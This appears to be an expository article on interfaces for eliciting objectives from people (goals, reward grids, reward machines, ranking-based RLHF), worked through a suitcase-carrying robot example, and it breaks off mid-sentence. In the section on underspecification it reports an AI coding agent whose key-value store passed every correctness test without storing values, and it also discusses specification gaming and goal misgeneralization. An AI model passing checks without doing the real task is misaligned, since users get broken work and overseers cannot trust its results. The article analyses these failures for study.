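# Interface design for eliciting objective specifications from people

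## Objectives, specifications and the interfaces that collect them

Objective specification is the task of telling a machine what to achieve. A robot that plans its own movements, or a program that learns by trial and error, needs a formal statement of the result a person wants, such as a list of conditions to make true or a table of points to collect. Few people write such statements by hand. Most tick boxes, fill in numbers, choose the better of two videos or type a request, and software converts the input into something the machine can act on. The screen, form or dialogue they use is an elicitation interface.

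An *objective* is what a person wants a system to bring about, whether or not they have stated it. A *specification* is the formal statement the system acts on, and *behavior* is what the system then does. The three can differ, though everyday statements such as "we told it to clean the kitchen" don't distinguish them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on whether rewards can express every goal, covers the case in which a designer has the preferences and a separate learning agent maximizes the reward. An elicitation interface is the channel between the designer and the agent.

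### One wish in four forms

Suppose Ana wants a robot to carry her suitcase from the door to the desk and put it down. This example adapts a task from *Goals vs. Rewards* (2025) by Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, a study in which people, most of them without AI training, entered objectives for simple robots.

A *fact* is a statement about the task that is true or false at a given moment. The table below lists the six facts that describe Ana's room, one per row. The robot has five *actions*: pick up, move, put down, drop, and exit, which ends the task. Each action requires certain facts to be true beforehand and changes others. For instance, after the robot picks up the suitcase, "the robot is holding the suitcase" is true and "the suitcase is on the floor by the door" is false. The suitcase ends up upright if the robot puts it down, but not if the robot drops it. A *trajectory* is one complete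 run, with every situation and action in order. In the trajectory Ana has in mind, the robot picks up the suitcase, moves, puts it down, and exits.

On the simplest interface, Ana specifies a *goal*, a set of facts that must be true when the task ends. She ticks two facts, and the robot searches for the shortest sequence of actions that makes both true.

| Fact | Goal | Pick up | Move | Put down | Drop | Exit |
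|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is by the door | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot is by the desk | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot is holding the suitcase | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The suitcase is on the floor by the door | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The suitcase is on the floor by the desk | ✓ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The suitcase is upright | ✓ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The five columns on the right are a *score grid*. They express the same wish as a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, whose total over time the system tries to maximize. Each cell holds the points that the robot collects if it takes that action while that fact is true, and where several facts are true the points add up. In the notation of Rani and colleagues,

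$$R(s,a)=\sum_{f\in s}R(f,a)$$

where $s$ is the set of facts true at that moment and $a$ is the action. Later rewards count for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so 100 points on the robot's fourth action are worth $100\gamma^3$ at the start.

With $\gamma=0.9$, Ana's run scores $100\times0.9^3=72.9$. A run in which the robot drops the suitcase at the desk scores half that, 36.45, because only one of the two facts is true at the exit. Leaving immediately scores 50 because the suitcase was upright to begin with. Ana's run scores highest here, but at $\gamma=0.75$ it scores only 42.2, so a robot that maximizes its score leaves immediately.

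This grid follows Rani and colleagues' general recipe for turning a goal into rewards, which puts the same positive number in the exit column for every goal fact and zeros elsewhere. They call its validity straightforward because they reason that the robot earns points only if it exits with the goal met, but this is true only of a goal with one fact. With two or more, their summing rule also gives points for partial success, and the recipe works only when the discount factor is high enough (here, above about 0.79). A person filling in a grid could easily make the same small mistake, and would be unlikely to notice it on a screen that left out the discount factor. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats rewards and discounts as inputs that a designer can supply separately, and whoever sets the discount is in effect writing part of Ana's specification.

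Ana could instead watch three runs and rank them. She puts the careful delivery first, the dropped suitcase second and the robot that never left the door last. She enters no facts or numbers, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that fits her order. The grid above puts the right run first but reverses the other two, giving 50 points to the robot that did nothing and 36.45 to the robot that dropped the suitcase. Changing the scores to 80 for "by the desk" and 20 for "upright" corrects the order (72.9, 58.3 and 20). So would many other pairs, since with $\gamma=0.9$ and the other cells at zero, any grid fits if "upright" is worth more than zero but less than about 73% of "by the desk". The ranking thus gives information about relative importance that two ticks cannot, but it does not determine the exact scores.

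Or she could write a sentence: "Take my suitcase over to the desk and leave it there." This takes the least effort, but it leaves out the word "upright". *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems, mostly for work such as writing, coding and design, and distinguishes three possible reasons for such a gap. Ana may not care how the suitcase lands. She may care but think it too obvious to mention. Or she may not have thought about it, and will find out that she cares when she hears the suitcase fall over. Her sentence is the same in each case, but the sensible response is to fill in a reasonable value in the first, check a guess with her in the second, and show her some alternatives in the third.

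### What makes a specification correct

Rani and colleagues judge a specification against a description of the task and one target trajectory. The specification is *correct* if the target trajectory is among the shortest for a goal, or among the highest-scoring for a grid. Otherwise it is *misspecified*. Ana's two ticks are correct. If she also ticks "the robot is holding the suitcase", the robot has no plan, because putting the suitcase down makes that fact false and no sequence of actions ends with all three facts true. This mistake is easy to make because the robot holds the suitcase for much of the run. Ticking such temporarily true facts was the most common error with goals in the study.

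A specification is *underspecified* if some other trajectory is also among the best. Ana gets there by ticking only "the suitcase is on the floor by the desk": the robot can now put the suitcase down or drop it, in equally few steps. Her intended run is still one of the best, so the specification remains correct in the formal sense. That sense is a low bar. Under a grid full of zeros every run scores zero, all runs tie for best, and the blank grid is therefore correct for any target whatever. (Rani and colleagues use this very grid in one of their proofs.)

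A specification is *overspecified* if it singles out the target trajectory but a smaller one would too. Size is the number of facts in a goal or the number of non-zero cells in a grid. If Ana adds "the robot is by the desk" to her two original ticks, she has overspecified, because the robot ends up by the desk anyway.

The study's scoring departs from these definitions in one way. Rani and colleagues marked incomplete lists of goal facts as incorrect, and would have marked Ana's single tick incorrect too, although by the formal definition some incomplete lists are correct but underspecified.

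The two faults have different consequences. With the single tick, the robot can drop a suitcase containing a laptop and still correctly report that it has reached the goal. Rani and colleagues associate underspecification with unexpected behavior and with *specification gaming*, in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. They write that overspecification may reduce the set of optimal solutions and keep a system from finding a creative one.

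By their own definition, though, that second drawback cannot appear in the task for which Ana wrote the goal, because the padded and minimal goals pick out the same trajectory. It appears when the room changes. If someone installs a conveyor belt that carries suitcases upright from the door to the desk, the two necessary ticks let the robot load the belt and stay put, but the extra tick sends it across the room for nothing. If someone has also roped off the desk, the extra tick leaves the robot without any plan, and the suitcase stays at the door. Overspecification can therefore waste effort or block the task, but Ana at least sees a robot standing still and can ask why, whereas the dropped suitcase passes for a success until she opens it.

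A recent case of the more dangerous fault comes from software engineering. An AI coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. Its version ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The tests used predictable values, which the new code regenerated on demand. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to written requirements that left out the need to keep whatever values clients supply, and to test conditions that did not resemble real use. They remark that few people would think to write down that a store must store things, adding "certainly we didn't!" Better test data alone would not have added the missing requirement to the specification.

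### Where error enters

People's objectives can be incomplete before they use any interface. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list everything relevant to choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. Among the 62 who completed the forms correctly, the average was 7.4 objectives. When shown a master list of 28, they ticked an average of 13.6 as relevant. People may tick items on a long list that they would never weigh in practice, so the raw counts perhaps exaggerate the problem. But 71% had failed to list at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, which is harder to explain away. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, argue that people also refine and reorder their goals as they work, and discover some of them only by acting.

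People make further errors when they turn an objective into a specification. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines this misspecification as a gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented. Some of these mistakes come from forgetfulness, but Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, emphasize that people choose a specification by imagining what the robot will do with it, and may imagine wrongly. In their example, a user asks for a cup of tea, and the robot makes it from poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard because those are closest. The user may never have considered that a robot could use them. Asking "are you sure that is all you want?" would not help, because the user cannot imagine the missing condition.

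Ana's single tick may have the same origin. If she believes that the robot can only set things down gently, then "the suitcase is on the floor by the desk" is a complete goal in the task as she pictures it. But the robot can also drop things, so the same tick is underspecified in the actual task. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) extends the argument to reward functions, with an example in which switches work the opposite way from what the person believes. The paper proves that in some cases every reward function that is right in the person's picture of the task is wrong in the robot's. Choosing the numbers more carefully cannot help in those cases, so either the person has to learn how the robot works or the robot has to take her mistaken beliefs into account.

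A system that learns can behave wrongly even when its specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, a bot that knew the order accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept collecting penalties, although its training had rewarded only visits in the correct order. In another of the paper's examples, more varied training removed a similar fault. An elicitation interface cannot fix this kind of failure, because changing how a person ticks, scores or ranks would not remove the fault.

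### Rival views, and a doubt about all of them

Researchers disagree about how much of the translation people should do themselves. Some think people should enter the objective directly, as facts or scores, because this lets them keep more control over how the system interprets it. Rani and colleagues found some support for this view in small samples, where participants entered reward functions about as successfully as goals.

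Others prefer to infer the objective from people's reactions. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a system learns from human feedback instead of a reward function that an engineer wrote, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ana would only have to say which of two runs she prefers. But the algorithm needs a *preference model*, an assumption about how her hidden reward function produces her answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) warn in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that an assumption that describes people poorly can yield a poor approximation of what they want.

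A third proposal is to have a language model draft the specification from a conversation. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, by Blair, Larson and Law, presents a dialogue system that takes users through rounds of reflecting on what they value and spelling it out. The result is still a specification, and Rani and colleagues question whether a user's words contain enough information to produce it.

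Each of these approaches assumes that Ana has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often do not. They draw on Converse (1964), who found only a weak correlation between the same people's answers to the same political questions months apart, and Slovic (1995), who argued that people construct preferences when asked for them. They accept that many judgments are stable, particularly choices between a clearly better result and a clearly worse one. Ana's wish not to have her laptop dropped is presumably stable, but she may never have considered how many seconds of delay she would accept for a gentler landing until a form required a number.

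## The case for letting people enter goals or rewards directly

If Ana knows what she wants, the most obvious way to tell the robot is to have her enter it herself, in the form the robot will act on. She can then read the specification back and compare it with what she meant. If the robot drops the suitcase, she can look for the missing tick and add it. If she ticks facts that can't all be true together, the planning software finds no plan, and she learns straight away that something is wrong.

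She has a harder time tracing a fault when an algorithm infers the objective from her rankings. Many score grids fit her order of the three suitcase runs, and the algorithm chooses among them using a preference model that she never sees. If the robot then misbehaves, the fault may lie in her answers or in the model, and she has no obvious way to find out which. Rani and colleagues describe this as a loss of control over how the system interprets what people tell it. A tick needs no preference model, because the planner treats every tick, whoever made it, as a fact that must be true at the end.

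Some guesswork remains, but Ana now has to do it, by predicting what the software will do with her entry. Anyone who takes a tick to mean "true at some point" will predict wrongly. So the case for direct entry depends on whether people can see the consequences of their entries and correct mistakes.

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 35 people, although they edited a robot's plan (its sequence of actions) rather than a goal or a reward function. Each participant typed a request, such as setting a table, and a language model turned it into a plan for a two-armed robot. Participants could try out the plan in simulation. Everyone used three versions of the interface: one hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and one showed every step and allowed edits. People rated their control higher with the editable plan than with the hidden one (3.50 against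 3.15), and rated the system more transparent (4.77 against 4.34). Showing the main steps without allowing edits made no significant difference to either rating. One participant found typing a position much easier than describing it in words.

However, they did not complete significantly more of the task. They also found the editable plan more work than the display-only one (37.9 against 29.9 on a standard workload questionnaire), though the difference was significant only in the easiest of the three tasks. The study is decent evidence that people feel more in control when they can edit what the robot will do, but it provides no evidence that they get better results, at least in ten minutes with a new tool.

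Designers of direct-entry tools also disagree about how much to put on the screen. *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two interfaces. In one, the user enters the goals, the actions the robot may try and the features of the surroundings that matter. In the other, the user enters only the goals and the software fills in the rest, which saves work but hides more of the specification. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) point out that a goal contains no explicit information about which actions the robot will take, so their goal-based tool gives users visual feedback on the programs they write.

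### Selecting the facts that must be true at the end

Before Ana can tick any facts, a designer has to list them and write down the starting situation and what each action requires and changes. The planner then looks for the shortest sequence of actions that makes her ticked facts true, and the facts she leaves blank can end up true or false. Rani and colleagues kept their tasks to six or seven facts and four or five actions. With six facts there are only 64 possible goals, counting the blank form.

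Ana doesn't specify how the robot should get there, which keeps the form short but limits what she can ask for. Suppose the floor between the door and the desk is wet, and she wants the robot to go round by the window. Both routes end with the suitcase upright on the floor by the desk, so the planner will choose the direct route whatever final facts she ticks, because it is one step shorter. A designer could fix this by adding to the plain checklist either a fact about where the robot has been, such as "the robot has been to the window", or a way to enter two goals in sequence.

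A goal also does not rank failures. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small maze that has a goal square and a fire square. If the task is only "reach the goal", an agent that walks into the fire has failed no worse than one that never leaves the start. Likewise, if the robot cannot deliver the suitcase upright, the two ticks on Ana's checklist give it no reason to prefer leaving the suitcase by the door to dropping it at the desk.

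### Filling in a grid of scores that add up

A score grid can fill both gaps. Ana's grid has thirty cells, one for each pairing of a fact with an action. At each step, the robot receives the scores that pair its action with each fact true at that moment. Later scores count for less, and an algorithm searches for the behavior with the highest total.

Rani and colleagues state the advantage of rewards over goals as their Proposition 1. For any run that the robot could carry out and in which no situation occurs twice, some reward function makes that run optimal, even if no goal does. They prove this by noting that a run with a detour cannot be a shortest plan, so no goal will produce it, while a reward function of all zeros makes every run optimal.

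The proof is valid, but a blank grid doesn't help Ana, because the robot might do anything. She needs a reward function under which her run scores higher than every other run, and the proof does not supply one.

If every combination of situation and action has its own number, some set of rewards will make the intended run score highest, provided that run never repeats a situation. A repeated situation might call for two different actions. The person can give zero to each action on the intended run and −1 to every other action in every situation, so the intended run totals zero and any departure from it totals less. An additive grid has far fewer numbers and cannot always do this, but it can handle the wet floor. The person adds a row for "the robot is by the window", splits "move" into "move to the desk" and "move to the window", and keeps the 50 points for each goal fact in the exit column.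 With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route scores 72.9 and the detour, which is one step longer, scores 65.6. Putting −10 in the cell for moving to the desk while by the door lowers the direct route's score to 63.9, so the robot goes by the window.

So rewards are more expressive than goals here, but the robot's behavior depends on the exact numbers. With a penalty of 8, the direct route still scores slightly higher than the detour, at 65.7. Ana might prefer to reward the detour instead, with a bonus for moving from the window to the desk. A bonus of 10 works. With a bonus of 20 and no time limit, the robot does best by leaving the suitcase at the door and going back and forth between the window and the desk forever, even though the larger bonus looks like a stronger version of the same request. Going back and forth earns a discounted total of 94.7, compared with 81.8 for delivering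 the suitcase by way of the window.

The grid cannot express some wishes, such as giving points only when two facts are both true. Because scores add, for any one action with everything else held fixed, the points for both facts together plus the points for neither must equal the points for one alone plus the points for the other alone. If Ana wants zero points when neither fact is true and zero when only one is, the score when both are true must also be zero.

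This is why Rani and colleagues' recipe for turning a goal into a grid, their Proposition 2, also pays for a half-finished job. In the suitcase task the recipe fails only at a fairly low discount factor, but in a longer task it fails at ordinary ones. Suppose a goal has two facts worth 50 points each, one of them is already true, and the other needs 7 more steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot can exit now for 50 points or finish the job first for

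$$0.9^7\times100=47.8$$

and so it stops early. With 6 steps to go, finishing pays 53.1 and it carries on.

If all $n$ goal facts have equal scores, $m$ of them are true, and the rest need $k$ more steps, finishing beats exiting now only when $\gamma^k>m/n$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Multiplying every score by ten changes nothing, because it scales the values of finishing and exiting equally. A longer list of goal facts can make the robot more likely to exit early. With three of four facts already true and a discount factor of 0.9, it will take 2 more steps for the last one but not 3. The outcome also depends heavily on the discount factor. With one of two facts already true, the robot will take up to 68 more steps at 0.99, but only 3 at 0.8.

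In Rani and colleagues' study, videos taught participants how the grid worked by adding each score to a running total as the robot acted. They don't mention a discount factor when describing the interface. Someone who learned from such a video would compare 100 points with 50 and expect the robot to finish, however many steps remained. The study's formal definitions treat the discount factor and the starting situation as part of the task description, not as part of what the person enters. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) instead defines an ordinary reward objective as a reward function together with a discount factor. By that definition, Ana's objective is incomplete because she has entered only the reward function.

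This can be fixed if the grid accepts negative numbers. In Ana's original room the robot is always either by the door or by the desk, so a score of −50 for exiting in both of those rows takes 50 points off every exit. Exiting now scores 50 with both goal facts true, 0 with only one true, and −50 with neither true. Stopping early no longer earns anything, so the robot finishes at any discount factor above zero. In the 7-step example, finishing is worth 23.9 points and stopping early is worth none. But an untrained person seems unlikely to come up with this grid, because it penalizes the robot for exiting by the desk, which is where it ends up in the run Ana wants. Software could easily insert the correction, but Ana would then see numbers that she did not choose.

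### Entering one number for each state

A form with a separate number for every combination avoids the trouble with combinations. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave such a form to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, for a small task called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a board with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The objective is to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible.

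The person enters four numbers, and at each step the agent receives the one that matches its current state. Below are four ways to fill in the table. "Plain" is the objective itself, which gives one point for each step without hunger. "Earlier study" is the best table that Singh, Lewis and Barto found in 2009 for a version of the task that never ends. Two of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote the other two.

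| State | Plain | Earlier study | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

An additive grid could not reproduce the table from the earlier study. Addition would force the scores for "both" and "neither" to have the same sum as the two middle scores, but in the table the sums are 0.45 and 0.99. The table also gives more points for being thirsty and fed than for being neither thirsty nor hungry, which nobody would enter if they were rating only how pleasant each state is.

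Expert A did rate the states that way. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry seemed better than being only thirsty. Each judgment is reasonable on its own. But an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 points step after step, and under this table it does best never to leave. Like the robot going back and forth past the window, it can collect a modest reward indefinitely. Booth and colleagues attribute such mistakes to experts' tendency to score each state in isolation and forget that the scores accumulate.

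Expert B's table is correct when the food and water are in neighboring corners but wrong when they are in opposite corners, because the walk between them is longer. On the smaller of the two boards, the food is between 3 and 9 steps from the water, depending on the layout. An agent that starts out not thirsty has a 73% chance of staying so for 3 steps, but only a 39% chance for 9. Staying at the water for half a point per step is then worth more than making a long trip that will probably leave the agent thirsty before it eats. Nobody could spot this error from the table's four numbers alone, because whether they are correct depends on the distance.

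The table has no entries for location, so a person cannot use it to keep the agent off a particular square or to choose its route. Adding location would require 64 numbers on a board of 16 squares. With $n$ independent facts there are $2^n$ combinations, so the form soon becomes too long to fill in. An additive grid stays short because it has no entries for combinations.

How well a reward table works also depends on the discount factor. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 tables and ranked the tables by how long the agents went without hunger. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical orders). They measured performance over a fixed amount of training, so the result reflects how quickly agents learned from a table as well as what the table rewarded. Even so, someone who chose a table because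 it worked well at one discount factor would have little reason to trust it at the other.

### Rewards that depend on the stage reached

Even a complete table, with a number for every action in every state, cannot express every preference. Suppose the robot passes two pillars in a corridor, and Ana wants it to pass both on the same side, left or right, so that people can predict where it will go. The table would have to give left-left and right-right the same total, and give left-right and right-left lower ones. But it scores the choice at each pillar separately, so the totals for the two steady routes have the same sum as the totals for the two switching routes. If the steady routes tie for the best total, the switching routes must tie with them.

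Abel and colleagues prove that tasks with this structure have no suitable reward function, and they give "always move in the same direction" as another example. Some of these tasks still have none even if the designer can also choose the discount factor. Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that takes a full description of the environment and a set of acceptable behaviors, and either produces a reward function that makes exactly those behaviors optimal or reports that none exists. An interface could use it to keep people from searching for a reward function that doesn't exist. But the need for a full description limits the algorithm's use, and a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments yet, as Abel and colleagues show, have none that works in all of them.

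The pillar problem arises because the robot's state at the second pillar does not record what it did at the first. A *reward machine* adds that memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of stages with rules for moving between them, where the points available depend on the current stage. The paper's example is a robot that fetches coffee for an office full of fragile decorations. In the first stage the robot earns nothing, and picking up the coffee moves it to the second, where it earns one point for reaching the office. Breaking a decoration by stepping on it in either stage ends the task with no points.

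For Ana's wet floor, the first stage would last until the robot reaches the window with the suitcase. In the second, the robot would earn 100 points for exiting with the suitcase both upright and by the desk, and nothing if only one of these is true. Neither the detour nor the combination then requires carefully balanced numbers, and the robot has no reason to stop early. For the pillars, the machine would have one stage for "passed the first on the left" and another for "passed the first on the right".

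Like a goal, a reward machine consists mostly of conditions on facts, and like a grid, it can give different amounts for different results. Any ordinary reward function is a reward machine with a single stage. A reward machine's memory is limited to a fixed number of stages, so Ana could ask for three deliveries, with a stage for each, but not for "as many deliveries as there were orders" when the orders have no upper limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the idea to tasks that involve counting by giving the specification language a memory of its own. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and found, for instance, that reward machines and several alternatives can each express objectives that the others cannot, and that the most expressive forms are probably too hard for current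 methods to optimize in general.

Specialists have usually built reward machines by hand, along with the software that detects when a fact becomes true. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write the machines from one-sentence task descriptions. In 114 of 120 attempts across 12 tasks, the machine behaved identically to an expert's version, and the other six were malformed. With this approach, a person would check a diagram of stages instead of drawing one, which may be easier. Rani and colleagues call reward machines promising for ordinary users but leave comparing them with goals and grids to future work.

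## The case for inferring the objective from rankings and comparisons

Anyone who enters rewards directly has to predict how the numbers will affect a robot's behavior, which is hard even for experts. But if Ana watched a video of the robot going back and forth between the window and the desk, and another of a robot delivering the suitcase, she would immediately choose the delivery, without knowing anything about discount factors. People can often recognize the better of two results even when they could not write the rule that separates them. On this view, the interface should collect only people's judgments and leave the arithmetic to an algorithm.

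Judgments can also cover things nobody thought to put on the form. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short clips of a robot, with each clip's score shown above it. For some pairs, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower score, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or roundabout. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) note that people might not know what they want until they see it. They cite earlier work in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive the way they do, but wanted a more defensive one. Those people would have filled in a form wrongly, and a recording of their own driving would have been equally misleading.

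### What each format yields

Suppose Ana has clips of five runs. She can judge them in several ways, each of which gives the algorithm a different amount of information.

| What Ana does | Comparisons implied | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the better of two runs | 1 | Everything about the other three |
| Picks the best of the five | 4 | The order of the other four |
| Sorts them into a better two and a worse three | 6 | The order within each group |
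| Ranks all five | 10 | How large the gaps are |
| Rates each from 1 to 10 | Up to 10 | Whether she uses the scale evenly |

A ranking of $k$ runs implies $k(k-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so ten runs give 45. These carry less information than 45 separate answers because many of them follow from the others. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. Ten runs have about 3.6 million possible orders, and 22 yes-or-no answers are enough to tell that many apart. A ranking also can't record a circular preference (A over B, B over C, C over A), even if the person has one.

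Picking the best of several options is quick, but more options are not always better. Pukdee and Balcan (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyze data in which the best of $N$ candidates is paired with a rejected one. A larger $N$ widens the quality gap between the two, but it also leaves fewer links between comparisons for the algorithm to use in building an overall order.

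### From choices to a reward function

People sometimes choose the worse run, especially when two runs are close. The usual preference model, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the chance of each choice depend on the difference in total reward:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)}+e^{\beta R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Here $R(A)$ is the total reward of run A, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the run with the higher total reward. At $\beta=0$ the person picks either run with equal probability, and at a very high $\beta$ they almost never pick the wrong one. The formula assumes that people compare total rewards, which researchers dispute.

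The grid gave 72.9 points to Ana's careful delivery, 58.3 to the dropped suitcase and 20 to the robot that never left. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives Ana an 81% chance of choosing the careful delivery over the drop, and a 99.5% chance of choosing it over the robot that never left. The algorithm works backward from her choices, looking for the reward function that makes them most probable.

This formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 100 points to every run's reward does not change the result. Multiplying all rewards by ten and dividing $\beta$ by ten also leaves it unchanged. An algorithm therefore cannot distinguish a person with strong preferences from one who answers carefully using comparisons alone.

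The standard extension to rankings, the Plackett-Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of choices, each of the best remaining run.

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2\succ\dots\succ\tau_k)=\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

For Ana's three runs this gives $0.808\times0.979=0.79$. Some software instead splits a ranking into pairs and multiplies their probabilities, as if the person had answered each pair separately. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) takes this approach. The shortcut gives almost the same result here, but not when the runs are close. If all three are equally good, each of the six possible orders should have a probability of 1/6, but the shortcut gives 1/8 because it assigns a total probability of 1/4 to circular answers, which a ranking can't contain. It also counts implied comparisons as new evidence, which can make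 the algorithm too confident.

### Studies that compare the formats

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of question formats in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*. They asked 50 online workers to choose job offers for a fictional person whose preferences the researchers had defined in advance. In one minute, participants answered about 15 pairwise questions, or 8 to 10 questions that each added an offer to a ranking. The rankings implied far more comparisons (36 for nine offers), but all formats led to about equally good jobs, perhaps because the algorithm used only neighboring pairs from each ranking. Most participants still preferred ranking, although slightly more of them found it too much effort.

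Zintgraf and colleagues then gave the tool to two traffic experts in Amsterdam, who had to choose among 75 control settings judged on 11 measures. Both preferred ranking. They arrived at the same setting when ranking and at different ones when choosing between pairs. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only two people.

Rating one thing at a time seems to be the weakest format. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which 360 people each used one of six screens to steer software that summarized news or adjusted the colors of photos. Those who rated a single result at a time went through more rounds than those who chose between two or rated several side by side. They also took longer per item than those who rated several together. Some of the difference in rounds arises because several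 ratings per round give the software more data. But the difference in time per item suggests that people benefit from seeing the options together, even when they answer with numbers.

The largest advantage for comparisons comes from a study of legal tasks. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged them. For some tasks the lawyers scored each answer against an expert's list of criteria, and for others they chose the better of two answers. Their choices favored the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and their scores did so 54.2% of the time, where 50% is chance. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring took 4.7.

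However, the better answers were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which answer was longer, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share held across the whole study, the lawyers would be right about 56% of the time without the help of length. This correction could be too large, because length may be part of quality in legal work. The lawyers were also applying someone else's criteria, which is a different task from entering their own.

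Judges also tend to agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalized the numbers. The comparisons gave an order but no scale, so the researchers set the scale using paintings with closely matching ratings. Two much smaller studies had less clear results. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight raters agreed more when comparing but were not significantly faster. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), some of the handful of raters matched other people's judgments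 better when comparing, and others did when rating.

Comparing groups of runs instead of pairs gives an algorithm more data per minute. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten people who use reinforcement learning at work. Participants provided 86.7% more preferences in the same time when comparing groups, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The robots they trained with groups scored higher on average, but the sample was too small for the difference to be significant, and participants found the tool harder to use. In the paper's simulations, when both methods supplied the same number of preferences, groups chosen by the software did worse than pairs. A preference implied by a group comparison therefore seems less useful than one given directly.

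### From stated aims to weights

People in these studies mostly choose the better option without being asked why. A robot that has to act in new situations needs a reward function, and an algorithm can find one with far fewer questions if it starts with a list of the quantities that matter. Kompatscher and colleagues cite a figure of over 700 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to walk forward without such a list. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a way to write the list and then find the weight of each quantity.

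Shi and Knox start from Ralph Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), which advises people to work out what they value before looking at the alternatives. The person lists everything they want from the task and asks why each item matters, until they reach aims that matter in themselves. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, and "avoid tolls" is a way to save money. The person then chooses a measure for each aim, such as the trip's duration in seconds and its cost in dollars. Some measures fit less well, such as peak acceleration, which they suggest for avoiding collisions, because a car can hit a cyclist without much of a jolt.

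The list may now contain redundant quantities, so the next step removes them. Someone draws a map of which quantities cause which, and an algorithm finds the set that is easiest to measure and accounts for the rest. The reward function can omit a quantity if all its causes are accounted for. This can partly undo the work of asking "why". If traffic and distance are easier to measure than travel time, they may replace it, even though the person cares about time. The replacement is safe only if the map is complete and the weighted causes track travel time closely.

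The reward function adds up the remaining features, each multiplied by its weight: $R=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n$. Every possible set of weights is a point in a space with $n$ dimensions. If the person prefers run A to run B, their weights must satisfy

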